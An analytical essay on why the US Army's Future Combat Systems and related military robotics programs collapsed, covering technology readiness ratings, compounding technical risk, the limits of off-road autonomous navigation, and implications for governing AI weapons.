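# Why ambitious military autonomy programs collapsed, and what that implies for governing AI weapons

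## What Future Combat Systems was, and how a weapon program is supposed to reach the field

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was a US Army program that ran from 2003 to 2009 to build a family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, sensors and munitions that would share one network. The Army set out to design an entire brigade, a fighting unit of a few thousand soldiers, from scratch. It was the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned, according to *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an after-action study the Army commissioned from the research organization RAND. The Army spent roughly $14 billion on FCS. In April 2009, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates moved to cancel the crewed vehicles at the center of the program, and in June the Pentagon ended the whole program.

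FCS included robots, and some of them fell short, but the reasons Gates gave for the program's failure concerned armor, money and contract terms. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a stated function, such as driving or choosing a target, without human input while it does so. How much problems with autonomy contributed to the failure depends on what the Army was trying to build and how far it had got.

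### Information in place of armor

The idea for Future Combat Systems grew out of two deployment problems in the 1990s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Army needed six months to build up its forces before it could fight. In 1999 it missed the 78-day air campaign over Yugoslavia. Its powerful heavy divisions moved slowly, and the light forces that could arrive quickly lacked firepower. That October General Eric Shinseki, the Army's Chief of Staff, announced that the Army would aim to deploy a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours, and five divisions within 30 days.

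Those deadlines limited the vehicles' weight. Each had to fit in a C-130 transport aircraft, so it could weigh only about 20 tons, while an Abrams tank weighs more than 60. RAND traces the limit to wargames of the late 1990s, in which very large vertical-takeoff aircraft carried armored vehicles around the battlefield. No such aircraft existed, so the C-130 took its place. RAND also faults the Army for treating the wargames, which were meant to reveal problems, as proof of the concept.

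A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry a tank's armor, so the Army proposed to protect its soldiers with information instead. Drones, robots and ground sensors would find the enemy, and the network would combine their reports into a shared picture. A commander would then pick a weapon, often one well out of the enemy's sight, and destroy the target before it came within range. The U.S. Army's *FCS 18+1+1 White Paper* (2004) used the slogan "see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively."

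Every step in that chain had to work, because a crew that failed to see the enemy first would meet it in a lightly armored vehicle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out this dependence early. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, called the network the "linchpin" of the other requirements, because fast, good information would make small vehicles lethal and survivable, and small vehicles would make the brigade quick to deploy. Engineers call such a design a system of systems, meaning separate systems that must work together to produce a result none could produce alone.

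By 2007 the Army counted 14 systems, plus the network, plus the soldier. Eight of the 14, as a white paper by the U.S. Army (2007) lays them out, were crewed vehicles: a gun vehicle to do the work of a tank, an infantry carrier, a self-propelled cannon, a mortar carrier, and vehicles for reconnaissance, command, medical care and recovery. The other six were:

- two types of drone, one small enough for a backpack and one for the whole brigade;
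- a robot of under 30 pounds for tunnels, sewers and buildings;
- a 2.5-ton robot called the MULE, in three versions, to carry soldiers' packs, clear mines or carry weapons;
- unattended ground sensors;
- a launcher that held 15 missiles in a box and fired them by remote command.

Sources differ on the number of systems because it changed. The 2003 baseline had 14. A restructuring in 2004 raised the count to 18, and in 2007 the Army went back to 14 by dropping two mid-sized drones, a larger armed robot and a field of networked munitions.

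### Six years, and how they ended

The Pentagon approved the start of development in May 2003. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) notes that at that point the Army had not fully defined the individual systems or how they would interact. The Army gave much of that work to a lead systems integrator, a contractor hired to help define, manage and assemble a whole program and choose its other suppliers. Boeing held the role, with Science Applications International Corporation as its partner.

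In July 2004 the Army restructured the program. It added four years to the schedule, restored systems it had deferred, and set up a unit of soldiers to try out the equipment. It also promised to give existing brigades finished pieces before the rest was ready, and called these early deliveries "spin-outs." GAO welcomed the extra time and noted that the restructuring had also made the program bigger.

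Meanwhile, the Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs killed soldiers in lightly protected vehicles. In response, the Pentagon spent $25 billion on MRAPs, heavy trucks built to survive mines and ambushes. FCS, by contrast, was meant to replace the Army's tanks with lighter vehicles.

Gates gave his reasons on April 6, 2009, in a speech on the coming budget, reposted as *SecDef Budget Statement* (2009). He said the vehicle design left "significant unanswered questions," and that vehicles that traded armor for awareness did not reflect the lessons of the two wars on insurgency and close-quarters fighting. He also said that the program had no place for the MRAPs and that the contract's fee structure gave the government little leverage over cost. Because the vehicle part was estimated to cost over $87 billion, he wanted more confidence in the strategy, the requirements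 and the technology before going on. He told reporters that he would have made nearly all of that day's decisions whatever the size of the budget.

In testimony to a House subcommittee that May, Gates challenged the program's founding premise that "near-total situational awareness" could make up for lighter armor (*Statement of Secretary of Defense Robert M. Gates*, 2009). Gates argued that ambushes and urban combat had contradicted it. This is a stronger objection than cost or delay, because if Gates was right, a program that ran on time would still have delivered the wrong vehicle. Gates did not blame the robots in either statement.

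In April 2009, Gates proposed ending the vehicle portion of FCS and keeping other parts. Newspapers misreported this as a proposal to end the whole program, and the Los Angeles Times corrected its story in *For the Record* (2009). The program itself ended on June 23, 2009, when the Pentagon's acquisition chief signed a memorandum telling the Army to replace it with several separate programs.

The surviving systems went into a package for infantry brigades: the boxed missiles, two kinds of ground sensor, the backpack drone, the small robot, a radio and a kit to connect them. Most of these items did not last. According to RAND, the small robot was the only one that testers recommended for immediate fielding, and the Army approved 48 of them for a brigade in Afghanistan. The Pentagon canceled the cannon, the most advanced of the crewed vehicles, in December 2009. The pack-carrying and mine-clearing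 versions of the MULE followed in January 2010, and the navigation system meant for the larger robots in August 2011.

Gates put the vehicle money toward a successor, according to Government Executive's *Defense chief to tap Army modernization funds for new vehicle program* (2009). That successor became the Ground Combat Vehicle, whose designers inherited more than 450 technical documents from FCS. The network idea has lasted longest. Douglas Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, defended it in an interview for The National Interest's *This Failed Combat Program Is Still Transforming the U.S. Army*, but the Army now builds its network very differently, as "a collection of many, many programs", and fits vehicles to it separately.

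### What the robots were supposed to do by themselves

FCS was mainly a program for crewed vehicles and a network, though it also included robots. Its documents still often use the word "autonomous", for several functions that have little in common technically.

| Function | What the machine does | Example in FCS |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Obeys an operator's steering commands; no autonomy | The small robot, which a soldier steered with a video-game controller |
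| Following a leader | Keeps to the path of a soldier or vehicle ahead | The MULE, and crewed vehicles in convoy |
| Route planning | Finds its own way to a point and avoids obstacles | The backpack drone, whose route a soldier could change in flight |
| Detecting targets | Picks objects out of sensor data and suggests what they are | The reconnaissance vehicle's "aided target recognition" |
| Deciding to fire | Selects a target and attacks it | Nearest cases: the boxed missile and the munitions field |

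A machine can have any of these without the others. For example, a drone may navigate alone but carry no weapon, and a soldier may steer an armed robot by hand. Automating the mechanics of a shot is also different from automating the decision to take it. The mortar carrier, a vehicle with three people in it, had one of the most automated firing sequences in FCS. Software would compute the firing data and point the tube, a crewman would prepare the round, and the machine would load and fire it.

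The Army's own descriptions suggest that it did not mean its robots to choose human targets. The 2004 U.S. Army paper describes the larger armed robot as working "remotely" and the ground robots' navigation system as "semiautonomous." Three years later, the Army planned a hand-carried controller that a soldier on foot would use to operate the missile launcher and every ground robot, including the armed one.

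Two items, a missile and a field of munitions, came closer to being autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The missile received its target before launch, but alongside its laser-guided modes it had an "autonomous" mode for use against armored vehicles, which have people inside. The munitions field was to organize itself on the ground and either attack or call in other fire. Commanders could arm it, switch it off to let friendly troops through, and arm it again. The 2004 paper puts the field under "positive control" of the command software but does not specify whether a person would approve each attack.

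In the two papers, the Army described its armed ground robots as remotely operated and never described one that would pick out people and shoot them on its own. But neither paper contains a rule about who decides to fire, and the 2007 list of planned network functions includes "full control and autonomy of unmanned systems and payloads," a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything. The Defense Department did not issue Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, until 2012, three years after FCS ended.

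### From requirement to production

A US weapon program normally begins when a military service identifies a need and writes down what it wants a new system to do. Boards of senior officers review the document, first within the service and then across all the services. Once they approve it, it becomes a validated requirement that a formal program can build on.

Program officials next assess whether the system can be built. They list its critical technologies, the new or newly applied ones the program needs to meet its requirements, and rate each on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) from 1 to 9. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 7, in a realistic one. The Defense Department recommended level 6 for entry into full development, but most FCS technologies were far below that level in 2003.

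Milestone B is the decision to enter full development, and from then on the program has an official budget and schedule. Engineers check in a preliminary review whether the design can plausibly meet the requirements, and in a critical review whether it is finished enough to build and test. Meanwhile, the developer runs developmental tests to find faults and check the design against its specification. At Milestone C, the Pentagon decides whether to begin production, usually in small lots.

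Operational testing checks whether the system works in use. Independent testers give it to ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this testing and reports to Congress. A robot can meet its full specification and still be too loud, heavy or slow for the soldiers who have to use it. Full-rate production is supposed to begin only after the results are available.

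RAND sets out the dates that the Army planned for these steps at the start, and the dates it was working to by the end of 2007:

| Step | Plan in 2003 | Plan in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone B (start of full development) | May 2003 | May 2003 |
| Preliminary design review | December 2004 | April 2009 |
| Critical design review | March 2006 | April 2011 |
| Milestone C (start of production) | February 2008 | April 2013 |
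| First unit ready for use | December 2010 | August 2015 |
| Initial operational test | June 2012 | September 2016 |
| Full-rate production | June 2013 | February 2017 |

The first plan allowed less than five years between the start of development and the production decision. The 2004 restructuring extended this to nine and a half years, which GAO estimated was about what the Pentagon typically needs for one advanced system, while FCS had 18 systems and a network. Under both plans, the Army would have declared its first unit ready more than a year before the operational test.

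The Pentagon ended FCS in June 2009, six years after it began and just after its preliminary design review, which had first been planned for the end of 2004. Congress had ordered a decision after that review on whether to continue the program. FCS never reached the tests that would have shown whether the complete brigade worked. Its record can help explain why the Army failed to get that far, but not whether the finished force would have fought well. Gates based his judgment on that point on experience with other vehicles in other wars.

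### What counts as a failure

Calling all such programs "failed" hides differences in what happens to them. Some are cancelled and the work stops, as it did on the FCS crewed vehicles. Others shrink and continue, as FCS did in 2007 when it lost four systems. Others change their names while much of the work continues. In September 2009 the FCS office became the Program Executive Office, Integration, and kept the equipment meant for the infantry brigades.

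In the remaining outcome, a machine works as its designers promised, but no service buys it. The Fire Scout helicopter drone, part of FCS, is only a partial example. The Army dropped it in 2010 and chose to modify a drone it already had, but the manufacturer kept developing Fire Scout, and the Navy had its own version. Experimental combat aircraft are clearer examples.

Counting a renamed program as dead overstates how often the technology fails. It is also a mistake to treat an aircraft as a technical failure, and blame its software, when the military decided not to buy it because of budgets or missions.

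The programs compared with FCS here met two conditions. Autonomy was a substantial part of what each program promised, and auditors, testers or the services left a public record detailed enough to show what went wrong. The second condition favors large American programs, because GAO and the Pentagon's test office publish so much about them, and programs that collapsed, because collapses attract investigations. Such a sample can show how programs fail but not how often, so the comparison also needs systems that reached the field.

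## How unproven technologies were scored, and why they matured late

When Congress ordered a decision on the future of FCS, it asked whether every critical technology had reached at least technology readiness level 6. By January 2009, the Army reported that 40 of 44 had, up from 10 of 52 when development began in 2003. These totals made the program look closer to ready than it was, because the ratings rested on weaker evidence than they appeared to, and even a sound rating of 6 left much of the engineering undone.

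### How a technology gets its number

NASA devised the readiness scale, and the Defense Department adopted it. A rating depends on how closely the test article resembles the finished product and how closely the test conditions resemble real use. At level 4, engineers show in a laboratory that rough, bench-built parts work together. At level 5, the parts perform the right function but need not have the product's size or weight. Level 6 requires a prototype test, which can still take place in a laboratory or a simulated battlefield. Level 7 requires a test in real conditions, such as aboard a test aircraft or vehicle.

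The Army rated the FCS technologies itself. Independent teams, some convened by the program manager and others from the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, then reviewed the evidence. They could lower a rating, as they did in 2007 for a tank round's guidance system until the Army supplied more information. GAO reported that 13 of the 37 technologies at level 6 were still waiting for this review in January 2009. Excluding those 13, the number at level 6 or above falls from 40 to 27.

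The ratings depended on who made them. In 2005 an independent team put 18 of 49 technologies at level 6 and expected the number to reach 22 by 2006. A year later, according to GAO, the program office put 35 of 46 at level 6 or above. Some technologies had jumped straight from level 4 to level 6, including the ducted fan, the enclosed propeller that lifted the backpack drone. The Army raised the fan's rating after a single demonstration in demanding conditions. One good flight is evidence that a design can work, but it is little evidence of how often it will. By July 2007 the count had fallen to 32, partly because the Army had misjudged a few technologies.

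GAO's tables bring together the Army's ratings and its forecasts for the rest of development:

| Date | Level 7 or higher | Level 6 | Level 5 or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program start, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 |
| Critical design review, 2011 (forecast) | 6 | 38 | 0 | 44 |
| Production decision, 2013 (forecast) | 44 | 0 | 0 | 44 |

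The total fell because the Army removed items from the list. By 2009 it no longer rated water purification, rapid assessment of battle damage, or equipment for vehicles to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. GAO noted in 2006 that the Army or another service was still developing the first five technologies removed. Some of the removed items were close to full maturity, so dropping them did not always make the program look better. The removals make percentages from different years hard to compare, because forty technologies are 91 percent of the 2009 list but 77 percent of the 2003 list.

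A list of critical technologies can also be incomplete. The FCS list had entries for target recognition and for collaboration between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, but no entry named for the larger robots' navigation software.

### Why the dates slipped

The Army deliberately started the program early because its leaders wanted it to help change the Army's culture and thought the risks were manageable. In 2001, according to RAND, the Army halved the time for working out concepts and requirements, and it entered full development without a technical analysis of most of those requirements. It therefore had little basis for predicting when the technologies would be ready.

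The Army repeatedly overestimated how quickly its critical technologies would mature. In 2003 it expected 87 percent of them to reach level 6 by 2005, and all of them by 2006. By April 2005 it expected only 31 percent to reach it in 2005, and the rest by 2009. In September 2006 it forecast 80 percent for 2007, but the actual figure was 73 percent.

Some technologies matured late because the Army changed the requirements. In the 2007 cutback it dropped a mid-sized drone and moved its planned laser designator to the backpack drone, which then needed a more powerful engine. The drone still had to fit in a backpack, and in 2007 no engine met all the requirements. The engine was one of four technologies still below level 6 in January 2009, along with an airspace-management tool, a radio waveform and a set of networking protocols.

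The rating of the active protection system, which was to destroy incoming rockets before they hit a vehicle, fell from level 6 to level 5 for a better reason. The Army had based the first rating on one design, then chose another that was less mature but more likely to meet the requirements. This was probably a sound engineering decision, but a team should make such decisions before it has a production schedule to keep.

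Other technologies were hard to develop. Software for merging reports from many sensors rose one maturity level in almost five years. As of 2007, eight technologies were only as mature as at the start, or less mature. GAO described the delays as normal for technology development, which is unpredictable, and concluded that the Army should have done this work before committing to a program.

A rating could also cover only an early version of a technology or some of its required capabilities. The Army rated "lightweight hull and vehicle armor" at level 6 in January 2009, but that rating was for a first version that it planned to use only in prototypes. It expected the version for early production vehicles to reach level 6 in 2012, and a final version to do so in fiscal 2014, after the production decision. The active protection system regained its level 6 after a demonstration against short-range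 threats. The original requirement also included defense against long-range antitank missiles, but the Army had put off demonstrating that until 2011 or 2012.

### Was level 6 enough?

Army engineers stopped tracking a technology once it reached level 6. They considered the remaining work to be system integration, meaning fitting finished technologies together. GAO disagreed, because fitting a device into a vehicle often means redesigning it to reduce its size, weight and power use, which GAO counted as technology development. By GAO's standard, drawn from leading companies and successful Pentagon programs, every FCS technology should have reached level 7 before development started in May 2003, but none had.

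The Army had reasons for treating level 6 as mature. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 but accepted level 6, and Congress set level 6 as the standard for the 2009 review. Testing a component in its vehicle is also hard before the vehicle has been built. GAO itself makes an exception for satellites, accepting level 6 as mature because a realistic test would have to take place in space.

But operating conditions on land are easier to reproduce in a test than those in orbit, and the tank gun is an example of what a level 6 test could leave unresolved. By 2006 the lightweight 120-millimeter cannon had reached that level in firings from a fixed stand. The Army had not yet fired it from a turret or a vehicle, and program officials could not be certain that either would survive the blast undamaged. A bad result could have forced a redesign of the vehicle, whether the problem was classed as technology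 or integration.

The Army's label also made an implausible schedule easier to accept. The Army had brought three technologies to level 7 or higher in almost six years, and it planned to bring 38 to that level in the two years between the critical design review and the production decision. GAO also said that even under the Army's definition, integration should happen in the first half of development. Doing it later would use up time and money set aside for showing that the whole system worked.

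GAO had the better engineering argument. The 2003 decision was unsound under either threshold, because 42 of the 52 technologies were below even level 6.

### The arithmetic of needing everything at once

FCS depended on its technologies working together, so small individual risks combined into a large collective one. If each of 44 technologies had a 95 percent chance of being ready on time, independent of the others, the chance that all of them would be ready is 0.95^44, or about 10 percent. If each had a 98 percent chance, the chance of having the full set would be about 41 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each technology would need about a 99.8 percent chance.

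These numbers are illustrative, and the real program did worse. Its 2003 plan called for every technology to reach level 6 by 2006, but in August 2006 the Army's own ratings put 76 percent at that level or above.

Independence is a strong assumption. Several parts of FCS relied on the same radios, for example, so they were likely to be late together. If the 44 technologies formed 11 groups of four, and each group was either on time or late as a unit, the chance of all 44 being on time would rise to 0.95^11, or about 57 percent, but any failure would delay four technologies at once. Competition for weight or money lowers the chance. Heavier armor could require a new engine, suspension and track, so solving one problem could create another, and the chance of complete success could fall below 10 percent.

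If each of the 44 technologies has an independent 95 percent chance of being ready on time, about two will be late on average. If the program can go ahead without any two of them, its chance of starting on time rises from 10 percent to 62 percent. FCS could spare some of its technologies, but probably not the ones that protected the crews. GAO suggested in 2006 that active protection, armor and mine protection might be important enough to decide whether the crewed vehicles went ahead.

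Performance shortfalls also compound. GAO asked in 2008 what would happen if the network, the active protection and the armor each fell 10 percent short. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently stops 80 percent of the attacks that reach it, so 0.8 percent get through all three. If each layer stops 72 percent instead, 2.2 percent get through, nearly three times as many, even though someone who examined each layer separately would see only a 10 percent shortfall.

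### The same habit in 2026

The Pentagon still starts programs with immature technologies. It now has a fast route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes or equipment it wants within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had multiple immature technologies at the start, some at level 3 or 4. GAO counts level 6 or lower as immature, except for satellites, so some of those programs might have passed the Army's old test for FCS. But GAO also found that the programs it reviewed generally started at around level 5 or lower, which would fail that test.

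Eleven programs began without naming any critical technologies. This is worse than a low rating, because the list prompts an assessment. One was the XM30, the Army's planned infantry fighting vehicle. The Army did not name the vehicle's critical technologies until seven years after putting the program on the fast route, and then judged several of them immature.

As a contrast, GAO points to the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison is not quite fair, since the F-15EX updates an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s. The trade magazine FCW (2016) reported that David Walker, a former head of GAO, put average cost overruns at 35 percent for programs with immature technology and 5 percent for programs with mature technology. Here too, immaturity may not account for the whole gap, because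 programs that need new technology are usually more ambitious in other ways.

Pentagon policy does not require programs on the fast route to start with mature technologies. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either require this or have programs develop immature technologies separately, and the Pentagon agreed. But the department's November 2025 acquisition strategy suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could look only at integration. That would make sense for programs whose parts already work, but for others it would repeat the assumption the Army made about FCS.

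### Software that learns

Software can be a critical technology under the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on readiness assessments. That can include machine learning, in which software derives its behavior from example data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. But a readiness level is harder to interpret for such software than for a gun or an engine.

FCS had an early version of the problem. Its aided target recognition software stayed at level 5 from 2003 to 2007 and had reached level 6 by January 2009. The level alone does not show which vehicles the software could recognize, in what weather, or with how many false alarms. These details matter a great deal for learned software because its performance depends on how closely the scene resembles the training data. A recognizer trained on tanks in open desert may miss tanks under trees, and an enemy who knows this will hide its tanks there.

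A rating can also become outdated when the software is updated. Engineers who retrain a model to correct one error can introduce others, and the test that earned the rating was done on the earlier version. The Army lowered some FCS ratings when it reassessed them, but the definitions of the levels don't require a new test after a change.

Alexander Lavin and colleagues proposed an adapted scale in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). It runs from level 0 to level 9, with a review at each step and a written record that stays with the technology as it advances. Its most useful change from the older scale is that it includes procedures for moving backward. A team that finds a fault in its data or assumptions returns to an earlier level, and a deployed system has a set route back into development. The proposal grew out of civilian work such as physics research and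 medical diagnostics, where nobody is trying to deceive the system. It also leaves each team to decide how much error is acceptable, and a military buyer would have to settle that before a rating meant much. A useful rating for a target recognizer would have to include the software version and the test conditions, and it would lapse when either changed.

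## Why robots that could drive themselves off-road were not ready

The Army wanted its larger FCS robots to cross open country without a driver. By the time the program began, American researchers had worked on this problem for two decades and had measured their progress.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, began a computing program and chose a self-driving vehicle as one of the projects to demonstrate its military value. The eight-wheeled Autonomous Land Vehicle carried its generators and computers in a fiberglass shelter. DARPA wanted it to reach 10 km/h off-road by 1989 and 80 km/h on roads by 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), published the year before the Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) program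 began.

The vehicle first drove on roads, where it averaged 3 km/h over a kilometer in 1985 and reached 20 km/h in 1987. In August 1987 it became the first robot to cross open country using its own sensors. In about a year of trials it attempted routes of several kilometers among gullies, scrub oaks and rock outcrops, and completed about 75 percent of them. It drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h, while a person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h.

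Those results make the vehicle look more capable than it was. It could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the engineers chose routes without smaller ones. The National Research Council cautioned that the cross-country speeds from this program and two later demonstration programs came from controlled scenarios and did not show how the vehicles would perform on unknown ground.

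When the program ended in 1989, the vehicle had reached half its planned off-road speed and a quarter of its planned road speed. It drove only in daylight and dry conditions, and ditches were a major problem. Engineers had to pack its electronics in dry ice, FlightGlobal reported in its coverage of the project's 25th-anniversary reunion. The program was more successful as research, because later robots kept its combination of slow planning and fast reflexes.

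### How a machine drives across country

A vehicle that drives itself off-road repeats these steps for as long as it moves:

1. Cameras and laser scanners measure the scene. A scanner gets distance from reflected light, and a pair of cameras gets it by comparing two views.
2. Software uses the vehicle's position and tilt at that instant to place each measured point in space. The points build up into a map of the ground.
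3. The software marks the parts of the map that the vehicle can cross. This depends on speed as well as shape, since a truck may roll over at 30 km/h on a slope that it could cross at walking pace.
4. It plans a route to the destination, which it may revise every few minutes, and a short path around whatever lies just ahead.
5. Faster control loops turn the path into steering, throttle and braking several times a second. A priority rule settles conflicts, for example between staying on a track and avoiding a rock.
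6. If the software finds no safe path, it stops or hands control to a person.

Mistakes in the first three steps ruin the rest, because no planner can avoid a ditch that is missing from its map.

Marked roads are easier for software to handle because the surface is nearly flat, the edges are visible, and anything that sticks up is an obstacle. In the 1980s, a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich used these regularities to drive at 100 km/h on the autobahn with software that detected road edges but not obstacles. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's road software treated anything above a certain height as an obstacle because it assumed a flat surface, an assumption that often failed in open country.

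Vegetation is hard for off-road robots because a laser scanner measures shape, and a dense bush has much the same shape as a boulder. Robots of the 1990s steered around bushes and clumps of grass that they could have driven through. But software that ignores anything bushy risks hitting a rock or stump hidden in the grass. By the end of that decade, researchers could use near-infrared light to tell plants from bare ground ten times a second, but they had not yet used it to tell grass from trees. One neural network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides performed poorly after the grass had been cut and turned brown.

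A ditch is harder to see than a rock of the same size. For a camera two meters above flat ground, a rock one meter tall fills about 5.6 degrees of the view from 10 meters away and 2.8 degrees from 20 meters. A ditch one meter wide fills only about 1 degree from 10 meters and 0.3 degrees from 20. Doubling the distance halves the rock's apparent height but cuts the ditch's to about a quarter, so the vehicle may not detect the ditch until it has little room to stop.

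Dust and smoke spoil a robot's sensor measurements by scattering laser light and hiding the ground from cameras. Vehicles on dry soil also raise their own dust. Neither the Autonomous Land Vehicle nor Demo II, the program that followed it in the 1990s, showed that a robot could drive through dust, smoke or wet weather.

Speed makes all of this worse. A vehicle moving at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

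*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *t* is the delay before it brakes and *a* is how hard it can brake. With a one-second delay and braking at 3 meters per second squared, both chosen for illustration, it needs about 9 meters to stop from 18 km/h and about 27 meters from 36 km/h. The faster vehicle has to recognize the same rock from about three times as far away, where the rock looks a third as tall.

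Demo II's cameras could detect an 8-inch obstacle from about 6 meters away, which allowed a speed of 3 mph, and a 16-inch obstacle from about 10 meters, which allowed 8 mph. To reach about 20 mph, the team used a course where the only obstacles were foam rocks 1.5 meters tall. Around the time FCS began, DARPA ran tests on courses that the teams had not rehearsed and counted how often an operator had to step in. These tests confirmed that off-road navigation was still extremely difficult.

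### The Autonomous Navigation System

For FCS, the Army ordered a kit of sensors, processors and software called the Autonomous Navigation System and planned to fit it to up to 13 types of vehicle, some of them crewed. General Dynamics Robotic Systems developed the kit as a subcontractor to Boeing. It was meant to let a vehicle follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier, and accept remote control.

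In 2009, the Pentagon began cancelling the vehicles meant to use the Army's Autonomous Navigation System. The Army kept funding the system and planned to mount it on the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, a robot that nobody had yet developed. The robot would carry interchangeable equipment, including gear to counter roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army cancelled both the navigation system and the robot in 2011. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) describes what was lost, in response to a question from a House subcommittee.

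The kit was further from ready than its completion figures make it sound. The Army and the contractor generally agreed that about 90 percent of the hardware and about 75 percent of the software was complete, and the kit had passed its critical design review. But General Dynamics was writing the software in three phases, each adding more autonomy, and it had finished the first and most of the second but only started the third. The remaining work included driving at higher speeds and following a soldier safely, which GAO expected might be slow and expensive.

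A soldier can be harder for a robot to follow than a truck, even though the soldier is slower. A truck keeps to ground that vehicles can cross, while a soldier may step over a log, squeeze between trees or drop flat under fire. The pack-carrying FCS robot weighed 2.5 tons, so it could kill someone if its software lost track of the soldier for a moment.

General Dynamics showed the kit on nine vehicles. The kit avoided obstacles and followed a leader or a route over varied terrain at moderate speeds, but not at the higher speeds the Army required. None of the nine was an FCS vehicle, because General Dynamics could not get any. The demonstrations were good evidence that the kit could be moved from one vehicle to another, but weaker evidence about the vehicles the Army wanted, since the slope or ditch a vehicle can cross depends on its weight, suspension and brakes. The Army cancelled the kit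 before independent testers could try it with ordinary troops.

### The ten-day review

In 2011 the Army assembled a group of robotics experts, called the Red Team, to advise its vice chief of staff on whether to keep investing. The team spent ten days comparing the kit with six alternatives, one of which was a broad category of commercial cars and trucks.

| System | Functions compared | Estimated cost per system |
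|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Navigation System | Remote control; following a road, vehicle or soldier | About $250,000 |
| Cargo-UGV (Marine Corps) | Remote control; following a road or vehicle | Over $300,000 |
| Ground Unmanned Support Surrogate (Marine Corps) | Remote control; following a soldier | Over $300,000 |
| Convoy Active Safety Technologies (Army) | Remote control; following a road or vehicle | No figure from GAO |
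| Mobile Autonomous Robotics Technology Initiative (Southwest Research Institute) | Remote control; following a road, vehicle or soldier | $150,000 |
| Commercial cars and trucks | Following a road or vehicle | No figure from GAO |
| Google's driverless car | Following a road | $150,000 |

The Red Team concluded that the kit offered nothing unique in basic navigation. Because the Army also had no validated requirement for such a robot, the team saw no justification for further investment.

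The team had no time for field trials and did not use test data or test reports. Its members relied on what they already knew of the systems and on demonstrations they had watched. Some of them worked at the Army's tank research center, which appears to have sponsored one of the rivals, the convoy system. GAO did not suggest that this affected the result.

A larger problem was that the team's conclusion concerned basic tasks in structured, predictable surroundings, and the commercial systems had driven almost entirely on paved roads. The team noted that the Army's kit had a wider range of functions, more demonstrations behind it and a proven ability to drive off-road, which some of the others lacked. The team's five measures also left out several of the kit's features: sensors that an enemy would find hard to detect, enough sensors to drive backward as fast as forward, and satellite navigation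 designed for combat. The Army had told General Dynamics to keep building to the original FCS requirements even after FCS ended, so these features added to the kit's cost but did not count in its favor in the comparison.

The prices are also hard to compare. The estimates for the Army's kit and the commercial automotive systems assumed production, while the others were based on prototypes. Protection against shock and electromagnetic interference added more to the kit's cost than anything else, and civilian cars don't have to withstand battlefield conditions.

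The team had good grounds for saying that other machines could follow a road or a truck, but much weaker grounds for judging whether any could replace the kit off-road. GAO found that most of the military's other ground-robot projects at the time were not close to the same stage of development.

The Army expected the cancellation to free about $2.5 billion in fiscal years 2013 to 2017. Most of that was probably for the new robot rather than for finishing its software. The Army had no separate estimate for completing the kit, but it had expected to spend $50 million on development in 2012. It turned down General Dynamics' offer to finish the work already under way for $35 million. According to Army officials, the Army still owns the completed hardware and may use much of the technical data for government purposes.

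### Weight, batteries and cold

Some of the FCS robots' faults were unrelated to navigation. The small robot, which a soldier steered by hand, had to run for 6 hours between battery changes at temperatures from minus 25 to 120 degrees Fahrenheit. At its preliminary design review in October 2008, it could run for no more than 5.4 hours at any temperature. In storage at minus 60 degrees, its motor lubricant decomposed and its battery became useless, so the Army planned to remove the batteries and store them specially. A December 2007 review of the larger robot, the MULE, found critical problems in reducing its weight, and GAO reported that the Army took ten months to resolve them.

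These are ordinary engineering faults, and armies can often tolerate them. The Army sent the small robot to Afghanistan even though it missed its battery target by a tenth. That robot did not have to navigate on its own, so a soldier could work around its limits by carrying spare batteries.

### Driving by radio

Soldiers can steer a large robot by radio if it cannot drive itself, but only while the radio link works. Russia had this problem in Syria in 2018 with the Uran-9, a tracked robot armed with a 30-millimeter cannon and antitank missiles. According to press accounts of a talk that year by a Russian defense ministry researcher, operators repeatedly lost control of the robot, twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away, although the Russian military had expected several kilometers.

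The US Army then ran into similar limits with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed vehicle meant to scout ahead of crewed ones and guard their flanks. The Army first planned light, medium and heavy versions but later settled on a single design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In September 2023 it paid four companies about $24.7 million to design and build prototypes. It planned to spend just over $900 million on development from fiscal 2023 to 2029 and to equip a first unit in 2028.

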